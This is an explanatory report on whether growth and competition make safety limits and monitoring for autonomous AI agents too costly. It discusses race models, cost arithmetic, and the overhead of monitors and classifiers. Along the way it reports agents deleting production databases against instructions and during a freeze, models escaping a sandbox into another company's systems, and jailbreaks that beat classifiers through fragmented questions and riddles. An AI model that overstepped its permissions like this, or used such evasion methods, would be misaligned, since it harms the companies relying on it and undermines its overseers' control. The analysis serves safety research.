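# Do incentives to grow faster make safe autonomous AI agents too costly to build?

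## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code, filling in web forms, sending messages and making payments. Most current agents rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose each step. Companies began to market such agents heavily at the end of 2024. Limiting what an agent may do and making somebody answer for what it does both take money and time, which companies competing for customers and investment have reasons to spend elsewhere. Some writers conclude that safe autonomous agents are too costly to build as long as markets reward growth. "Too costly" can mean several things, and a finding that supports the claim in one sense may not support it in the others.

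### A shop and its agent

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, browsers or payments, with little human direction. For example, an online furniture shop might use an agent to settle customer complaints. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, corrects the entry in the customer database and, if the customer seems to be right, pays a refund or orders a replacement, all without an employee directing the steps.

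Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, found no consensus on a definition in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so it listed common features much like these. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use "fully autonomous" more narrowly, for a system that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that nobody should build one, because the risk to people grows with the control that users hand over. The shop's agent is one level lower on their scale because it chooses what to do and when, but people decided beforehand which functions it has.

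IMDA also distinguishes the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The shop could let the agent take many kinds of action but make it ask each time, or allow it only a few and never make it ask. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. If they are right, the shop doesn't have to stop checking refunds because the model gets better. In the economic argument, the pressure to stop checking comes from competition instead.

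### Limits on the agent, and people who answer for it

A safety constraint is any limit, check or duty that a company adds to an agent's training, software or working rules to prevent harm. The constraints at issue here are resource limits and accountability measures.

A resource limit caps what the agent may use. The shop might allow 50 actions per complaint, ten minutes of running time, $5 in model fees and $200 in refunds. It might let the agent edit an address but not delete a customer's record, and connect only to the shop's own database and payment service. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write such limits as a formal contract with a separate budget for each resource, and the work stops as soon as any budget runs out. They also compared eight widely used software kits for building agents. All eight had a timeout and a cap on the number of rounds, but none had a proper budget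 in money. Such a budget might have helped in their opening example, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000.

Telling an agent not to do something is weaker than a permission limit, because an instruction works only if the model follows it. A permission limit is part of the software around the model and blocks an action whatever the model tries. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives.

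The type of limit matters too. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, wiped the production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it did so with a single call to the company's cloud provider. A cap on steps, time or spending would not have prevented this, but narrower permissions or a human approval requirement could have.

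Approval is one of the accountability measures, which make a person or company answerable for what the agent does. The shop could require an employee's consent before the agent deletes anything or pays out more than a set sum. This is close to an example from IMDA, the regulator, which accepts that constant human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. Logs record what the agent did so that somebody can reconstruct it later. For identity, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe a system that confirms which person or company is responsible and links that identity to the agent, without necessarily showing it to the public. They compare this to a license plate. Liability is the legal duty to pay for damage. An agent is not a legal entity and cannot owe money, so the loss falls on the shop, the company that made the agent, or whoever got hurt.

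Without agent identity, the other measures can fail. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim sees the harmful behavior and the company hosting the model holds the logs, but nothing connects the two. The paper offers a technical way to trace an agent to the account behind it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether agent identities and permission systems would work at scale, and listed implementation cost among the obstacles.

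"Resource limit" can also mean a cap on a whole industry. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose caps on the energy that data centers use, or "compute budgets" for AI as a whole. Such a cap binds every company under it, so none of them loses customers to a less restricted rival within the group. But it would not have saved the PocketOS database. In this report, "resource limit" means a cap on one agent unless the text mentions an industry.

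### The argument in four premises

A growth incentive is the reward a company gets for expanding revenue, market share, investment or the capability of its models faster than its rivals do. The safety tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safe, compared with building an equally capable system without the safety constraint. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of this tax, as well as money.

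1. A safety constraint costs something.
2. The company that adopts the constraint bears that cost.
3. Buyers cannot see the added safety, or will not pay for it.
4. Rivals without the constraint take the market.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made most of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), before language-model agents existed. They argued that safe development requires spending on testing, data and research that a company may never recoup through sales or avoided lawsuits, and that the company may also lose the advantage of being first. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the disadvantages of safe development into worse performance, money spent on development, and delay before release.

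The first premise is often true, but not always. The same essay gives an example of a negative tax. People preferred a small version of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. That training made the product useful enough to justify its cost. It is less clear whether a spending cap or an approval step can do the same, and the essay notes that content restrictions may carry a separate tax that the comparison leaves out.

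The second premise is right about who pays for a constraint, but it leaves out who is harmed without one. The $47,000 bill went to the team that had set no budget, and a spending cap would have saved that team money.

For the third premise, Askell and colleagues point to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect, and expect buyers of complex AI systems to be in the same position. An experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) offers some support. Participants decided whether to rely on AI systems of hidden quality, and they relied on them too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad systems were rare. Even partial disclosure helped markedly. The experiment concerned quality in general, not safety, but it suggests that rules can reduce buyers' ignorance.

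The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least direct evidence here. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes an informed guess, not a measurement, that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch supplier. A mathematical model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* supports the general direction of the premise, since each firm in it spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. However, it models a race to artificial general intelligence, where being first is worth an enormous amount, unlike in handling furniture complaints. Askell and colleagues admit that arriving second is often better in business, and they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

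### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw three conclusions from these premises. The weakest, which needs only the first premise, is that safety constraints are costly. Developers might still adopt them, just as carmakers install brakes despite the cost.

A stronger conclusion is that one company acting alone cannot afford the constraints. This depends on all four premises and on the constraints costing the company more than they save it. A constraint that costs little and prevents a large loss to the company itself is affordable however many rivals there are.

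The strongest version of the claim is that no competitive market can sustain the constraints. This would be true only if no law, insurer's requirement, shared standard or general shift in what buyers ask for could change the terms for all competitors together. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* claims only that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant taxes "if there is no enforcement of universal alignment standards". Askell and colleagues also stop short of the strongest version. They ask why drug companies, which also gain from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have already made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. O'Neill and colleagues come closer to the strongest version. They think AI is unlikely to improve human wellbeing while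 profit and an arms race drive it, and they would convert the main AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies.

So the dispute between the middle and strong conclusions is mostly about institutions, and measuring what a monitor or an approval step costs cannot settle it.

### When a constraint is affordable

Whether a cost is affordable depends on what stands against it. For a single task, a company that looks only to its own accounts adopts a constraint when

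k + d < s × Δp × H + v

In this condition, k is the running cost of the constraint and d is the business the company loses to delay. On the other side, H is the size of the harm, Δp is the fall in the chance of that harm, s is the share of the harm that the company itself bears, and v is the extra revenue from buyers because the agent is safer. This affordability condition is simple accounting and is not taken from a published model.

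Society as a whole gains whenever

k + d < Δp × H

The share s drops out because the whole harm counts, whoever bears it. The term v also drops out because it is money passing from buyer to seller. The condition treats the lost business d as a real loss, which it is when, for example, a customer gives up and a useful job goes undone. If the customer goes to a rival instead, the shop's loss is the rival's gain, so d should also drop out of the social side, though the danger moves to the rival with the customer.

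Some invented numbers show how far apart the two conditions can be. Suppose the shop's agent handles a complaint for $1, monitoring adds $0.20, and d and v are zero. Monitoring reduces the chance of a $10,000 loss from 1 in 10,000 per complaint to 1 in 100,000. It therefore avoids $0.90 of expected harm for $0.20, and society should want it. A shop that bears 10% of the harm saves only $0.09 and declines, while one that bears half saves $0.45 and adopts it. Monitoring becomes worthwhile for the shop when it bears more than about 22% of the harm.

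The safety tax is 20% in both cases, which is why a figure for the tax cannot by itself show that a constraint is unaffordable. Nor is every constraint worth having. If the possible loss were $1,000, the same monitoring would avoid $0.09 of harm for $0.20, and turning it down would be sensible for everybody. (What monitoring really costs is a matter of measurement, and $0.20 is only a convenient figure.)

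Competition affects the shop's decision mainly through d and v. Suppose the monitoring also slows the agent, and this delay costs the shop $0.30 per complaint (d) because customers are impatient. The shop that bears half the harm would then pay $0.50 to save $0.45, so it drops the monitoring, even though keeping it would leave society $0.40 better off. Demand from buyers can have the opposite effect. Without the delay, a shop that bears a tenth of the harm would adopt the monitoring if customers paid $0.12 more per complaint for it (v).

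The share s depends more on law and on who else happens to be harmed. PocketOS lost its own data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage that also affected the company's customers. For very large harms s shrinks further, because a company can lose no more than it has. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give such risks too little weight for this reason, and they also doubt that companies know their own risks well. In practice a company acts on its own estimate of Δp, so an overconfident company will reject a constraint that would have paid for itself.

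The condition holds prices and everyone else's behavior fixed, which is a weakness when many companies adopt a constraint together. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lets both change. In its model, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorized task, and the more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that affects everyone becomes. Each investor takes that likelihood as given, so private gain differs from social gain, much as it does when s is below one. But market forces also counteract diversion, because it raises the marginal value of useful work and so gives the agents a reason to do more of it. Checking the agents more closely does not always help. When all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets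 part of the intended effect. A small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare in the model if all firms coordinate to make it at once.

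## Why growth and competition are said to push out safety

Competition enters the affordability condition mostly as the business a company loses when a constraint slows its agent. Writers disagree about what makes that loss large. Some blame an economy organised around growth. Others have built mathematical models of rivals racing for a prize, in which safety can suffer even if none of the rivals cares about growth.

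### The case against growth

O'Neill and colleagues make the broadest argument. They draw on post-growth economics, whose supporters want wealthy countries to aim for wellbeing, equality and a sustainable environment instead of a rising GDP. They say large technology companies compete for profits, data and market dominance, and developers often train AI systems to maximise one measure, which can damage whatever that measure leaves out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all available matter, including people, into them. O'Neill and colleagues fear that developers in an economy devoted to endless growth would train a very capable system to pursue growth just as single-mindedly.

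The first remedy O'Neill and colleagues propose is satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. The furniture shop could ask its agent to answer every complaint within a day, keep errors below 1% and stay inside the refund limit, instead of asking it to close as many complaints as possible. O'Neill and colleagues would apply the idea on a larger scale, steering AI development between a floor of human needs and a ceiling of environmental damage.

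They propose industry-wide caps on energy and computing power because producers can respond to greater efficiency by making more instead of using less. They also suggest not-for-profit laboratories and a joint international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They prefer specialised tools, which people use to solve particular problems, to agents that make decisions on people's behalf. If governments adopted this last proposal, the cost of making autonomous agents safe would matter much less, because companies would build fewer of them.

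The paper is conceptual. It includes new calculations on other subjects, such as job satisfaction and exposure to automation in 417 occupations, but it does not measure what any safety constraint costs. Its weakest step is the inference from a company's goals to an AI system's goals. The shop wants to grow, but it gains nothing from an agent that pursues growth regardless of the consequences, and it may well want one that respects a refund limit. The inference is more convincing when a company trains an agent on a crude proxy for revenue, such as complaints closed per hour.

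### Rivalry without profit

Governments race too, so profit can't be the whole explanation. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but some of the physicists kept worrying until after the first test. Emery and colleagues attribute the haste partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so rivalry may not explain everything either.

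Making laboratories not-for-profit might not be enough, because two of them could still race if each feared what would happen if the other won. A single international institution would do more to slow development, mainly because it would have no rival.

Growth incentives still matter because they raise the value of winning. Investors who want quick returns can hurry even a company without competitors. But such a company can postpone a release by six months and sell to the same customers afterwards, whereas a company with competitors might lose them.

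### What a growing economy would pay for safety

Standard growth economics doesn't have to undervalue safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models an economy in which AI may make income grow rapidly, and asks how much of that income people should give up to reduce the risk of extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

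How much to spend on safety depends on what people would pay and on how much safety the money buys, which may not be much. Jones's baseline has a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

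Those inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low and money did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for these values, and a reader who thinks nobody knows how to turn money into safety could reasonably conclude that the best level is zero.

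Even a bill as large as 15.8% of GDP is worth paying in the model, but the model, like the social side of the affordability condition, treats society as a single decision-maker. A company that bears only a small part of the harm has no such reason to pay. Jones argues that AI laboratories don't take into account the huge costs they impose on others, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. One possibility Jones raises is a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. Jones agrees with O'Neill and colleagues that unregulated laboratories will do too little about safety, but they differ on whether to correct the incentives inside a growing economy or to give up growth as the goal.

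### Race models

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals divide effort between speed and safety, and being first brings a large reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential example. In their model, as Emery and colleagues describe it, each team starts with some level of capability and loses performance by investing in safety. The team with the highest remaining performance always wins, however small its lead. The more the winner invested in safety, the more likely the technology is to work without causing a disaster.

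The surprising result is that if the teams are hostile enough to one another, the danger rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities. In a preliminary draft, Emery and colleagues trace this to the assumption that the slightest lead settles the race. They add a parameter for decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Rivals cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close together, and take more care when they learn that they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. Less decisive races are generally less dangerous to begin with, and become safer when rivals know each other's capabilities.

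*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the claim that additional competitors make things worse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, or "doom".

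If more firms divide the same total industry resources, each has more rivals to beat, so it moves resources from safety to speed. Total spending on speed rises, and so does the risk of doom once somebody reaches AGI.

The number of firms also determines whether a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In an account of the model by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This might be why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while still investing billions.

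Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms in the market, they can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of the extra on safety. Beyond the critical market size, they raise the risk of doom. This complicates the case for the caps on computing power that O'Neill and colleagues want. A cap would delay AGI in either case, but in an industry of a few large firms it could also make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

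If a firm commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, provided they believe the commitment, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such policies improve welfare in some environments, and their results come from theory, not from data on firms.

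### A small contest

A contest simple enough to solve by hand shows where results like these come from. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what the published models contain. Each of n firms puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its own x divided by the total of all the firms' shares. The winner keeps a prize worth 1 with probability 1 − x. Otherwise its product fails and it gets nothing. A firm's expected payoff is therefore

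x(1 − x) / (total of all shares)

A firm raises x until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the worse chance of keeping the prize. Setting the derivative to zero, and then giving every firm the same share, leads to n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, and so to

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

Two firms put 1/3 of their effort into speed, five firms put in 4/9, and the share approaches 1/2 as the number of firms grows. Competition reduces safety here but does not eliminate it, because a firm that ignored safety entirely would be certain to lose whatever it won. The first few competitors add most of the risk. Going from two firms to five raises the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, and adding any number of firms after that raises it by less than 6 more.

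Suppose a winner whose product fails must also pay a penalty L. This divides the equilibrium share by 1 + L, so a penalty as large as the prize halves the share. If instead every firm loses L when the winner's product fails, the share is (n − 1)/(2n − 1 + nL).

| Number of firms | Speed share, no penalty | Speed share, winner pays 1 on failure | Speed share, every firm loses 1 on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
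| 2 | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 44% | 22% | 29% |
| Very many | near 50% | near 25% | near 33% |

Without a penalty, two firms would both gain from going slowly. If each put 10% into speed, each could expect a payoff of 0.45, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium. But if one firm kept to 10%, the other would do best by putting in 23%, which would raise its payoff to 0.54 and lower the careful firm's to 0.27. A private agreement to go slowly would therefore not last long unless each firm could check on the other.

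Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their model that a binding commitment by one firm does better. If one of the two firms fixes its share in advance and the other responds, the first does best by choosing 28%, and the second then slows from 33% to 32%. Both gain, but the firm that commits gains about 1% and its rival about 9%, so each would prefer the other to go first.

The contest also separates growth from rivalry. Growth enters through the size of the prize, and rivalry through n. If two firms face a penalty of 1 and the prize doubles from 1 to 2, the share that goes to speed rises from 17% to 22%. A third competitor, with the prize unchanged, would raise it to 20%. Either can push out some safety, and a lone firm would put almost nothing into speed whatever the prize, since it wins at any pace. (Impatient investors, who could hurry it, are not part of the contest.)

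Firms in the contest can also end up racing at a loss. With five firms and a shared loss of 1, each firm can expect to lose 0.14 by taking part, so all five would prefer that there were no race. But if one firm dropped out, the other four would keep racing, and the firm that left could expect to lose 0.27. This is milder than what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, because the contest is still worth winning.

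### When everybody shares the catastrophe

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a darker conclusion: the size of a shared catastrophe may not deter anybody. The players are two states, so no profit motive is involved. Each decides whether to deploy AGI first. It costs I to deploy, the prize is V, the system is safe with probability π, and an unsafe system costs each state D. If the loser gets none of the prize, the two payoffs are

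first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Being first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

In an invented example, π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 100. A state prefers to be first once the prize exceeds 12.5. Deployment has a positive expected value for that state only when the prize exceeds 37.5, and for the two states together only above 62.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, each state would deploy at an expected loss, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 12.5 while the second rises from 37.5 to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

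A state has more reason to race when it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, then with D at 100 it will deploy however small the prize, because it believes that going first protects the world. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

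Tan proposes two ways to change them. One is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys. Set at twice D, or 200 in the example, it raises the first threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states together. The other is to share the prize, and giving the second state 40% would have the same effect in the example. One way to share it is a windfall clause, an advance agreement to share very large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds in another race model that a clause agreed before a clear leader emerges can in theory guarantee full safety and still raise every firm's expected payoff.

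Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and treats the liability threshold as a direction more than a target. A liability of 50 would still raise the first threshold from 12.5 to 25. There is also a gap between the formula and the proposal. The formula charges the deployer only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal the deployer forfeits the money for skipping an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. If forfeiture were certain, 40 would do the work of 200 in the example. (Which liability rules actually exist for agents is a separate matter.)

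The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. Tan notes that a state could wait if it could verify that its rival was years behind. In the small contest, a shared loss does slow the firms down, as the last column of the table shows, because each firm chooses how safe its own product will be. Shared harm deters less than a private penalty of the same size.

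### A race played for money

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 of the participants they recruited online. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

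Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose Unsafe.

At 90%, in a race of nine rounds (the expected length), two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7. However, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who stayed Safe would win outright and average about 99. A lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize, so this was a very decisive race in the sense of Emery and colleagues.

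From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of their appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often on average, but the researchers added that group later, and it had a larger share of South Africans (67 of 97 members, against 24 of 105 in the 60% group). When the researchers included background and other factors in the analysis, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

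In one of the main analyses, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move had been Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and in the type of model they had planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker still. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, participants who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was significant only when the analysis also accounted for each person's first move. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

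More importantly, every participant had a rival. Without a group that played alone, or one that played for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some people may have played unsafely just for the higher pay in each round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they never varied the competitive structure and that their results show associations rather than causes. The experiment does suggest that many people will accept a large private risk in a race, and that they may match a rival's recklessness. It gives little support to the idea that raising the risk from high to very high restrains them.

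### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Critics object that this is wrong if a catastrophe is likely and bad enough. According to Tan, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which neither side gains by racing if the other holds back.

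The arithmetic is short. Suppose that winning is worth W, that a catastrophe costs everybody D, and that whoever builds AGI causes one with probability q. If both sides hold back, each gets nothing. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

q > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, neither side wants to build while the other holds back once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20%. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5%. But if one side is going to build anyway, the other faces the danger either way, and building too at least gives it a chance of winning. Above the threshold, racing and restraint are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

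Tan replies that the RAND paper describes the time before a race begins, when the players can still choose whether to cooperate. Once a race is under way, each side takes the other's acceleration as given. The two arguments are more compatible than this exchange suggests, because they make different comparisons. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy and compares being first with being second, while the critics compare building with a world in which nobody builds. A laboratory can choose that world only if it can trust its rivals to stop.

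The distinction matters for policy. A treaty needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to break it even if the other complies, but mainly needs verification in a coordination game. The race is a coordination game only if every serious competitor is above the line. A laboratory that puts q at 2%, and thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good, will want to build even if all the others stop, which gives the others reason to race too. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one is this optimistic.

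### From a race to a market

These models and the experiment all describe a race to build advanced AI, so their results may not apply to companies that sell or use constrained agents.

The market for agents is probably much less decisive. A company whose customer-service agent is slightly better than its rivals' may win some extra contracts, but it doesn't win all of them for good. In the small contest, five firms put 44% of their effort into speed when the chance of winning is proportional to x. They put in 29% when it is proportional to the square root of x, so that a lead counts for less, and 71% when it is proportional to the cube of x. Selling software to furniture shops looks more like the square-root case, while a race to AGI may resemble the cube case, in which competition comes much closer to removing safety altogether.

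The harms also differ. A catastrophe from AGI might happen once, to everybody, while a badly constrained agent causes smaller, repeated losses, often to the company that uses it, which can learn from them and change its supplier. Some constraints also take little effort away from development. Race models assume that effort spent on safety is taken from development, which fits months of testing before a new model's release, but a $200 refund limit takes very little of an engineer's time.

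The two settings overlap in the largest AI laboratories, which sell agents and are also trying to build AGI. A laboratory that feels pressured by the AGI race might take engineers away from permission systems for its agents, even if customers would have paid for those systems. The furniture shop is not in that race, so if it drops a spending cap or an approval step, the reason must be the constraint's effect on its costs and service.

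## What resource limits and monitoring cost

Whether the furniture shop keeps a constraint depends first on k, the cost of running it. When software enforces the constraint without human help, k is mostly the cost of computing power. Published figures from developers and researchers range from about 1% to almost 30% of the cost of running the model itself. The range is wide because the safeguards do different jobs, and because some developers have found much cheaper ways to do the same job.

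### OpenAI's monitoring system

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026. A month earlier, some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox (a closed software environment that limits what an agent's code can reach) during a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Until then OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For Astra, a model with possibly dangerous hacking skills, it monitors every use of tools.

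The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a language model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. The investigators examine what the agent did with its tools, any reasoning it wrote down, and the whole sequence of events, looking for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If the alert is about a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A later account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), lists four automated layers below the human response.

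OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the agents being monitored, though it says the figure varies substantially with the type of work.

The monitoring overhead is much less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing, unless nearly everything the company runs is monitored inference. Even in a cluster that ran only monitored agents, the monitors would use 20 units of computing out of 120, or a sixth, rather than the fifth that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes. If monitored inference made up a quarter of a company's computing, the overhead would add 5% to the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors.

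A spokesperson said that the 20% reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. That fits the premise that a company pays for the constraints it adopts, but it doesn't settle who pays for monitoring the agents that customers run. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that OpenAI also monitors all tool use in Astra's external deployment and describes the compute cost as significant.

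The 30-minute target probably keeps delays down, since the agent doesn't have to wait for an investigator before each action. An alert after half an hour could cut short a long intrusion, but it would have come too late at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

### Screening became much cheaper

Anthropic has published figures for one kind of safeguard in two successive years, which show how its cost changed. The safeguard is a set of classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless, in this case by looking for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on what users typed and another on what the model wrote. In an automated test, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards,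 compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. Attackers had been getting past the old pair of classifiers by splitting a question into harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model answer in riddles that made no sense without the question. The first step replaced the pair with a single classifier that read each answer together with its question. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute.

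They then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller one cost about a third as much to run and passed on about a tenth of the traffic, so together they cost about 43% as much as having the larger one read everything. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4.

In the last step they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal signals. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. This brought the total computation for monitoring to less than a fortieth of what the single classifier used.

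Starting from the 2025 figure of 23.7%, these changes imply an overhead of about 36% for the single classifier, 7% with the smaller classifier in front, and 1% with the probe. These estimates are rough because the systems did not all protect the same model, but *Exstill* reports that Anthropic also estimates the final system's overhead at roughly 1%.

Protection improved at the same time. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design, and 5 in 569,000 against the version with two classifiers. The final system did better still. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If the shop's agent had the same rates, false alarms would interrupt about 5 complaints in 10,000, compared with 38 under the 2025 system.

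Google's researchers use a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object-detection software from 2001, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most negative cases. According to *Exstill*, Google's probe combined with a language model does better than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Probes also save time. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a separate classifier took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check, while a probe that shared the model's computation took about 4. Over a complaint that takes 20 actions, the classifier would add one or two seconds and the probe less than a tenth of a second. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice either delay, so d, the business lost to delay, should be close to zero for this kind of monitoring.

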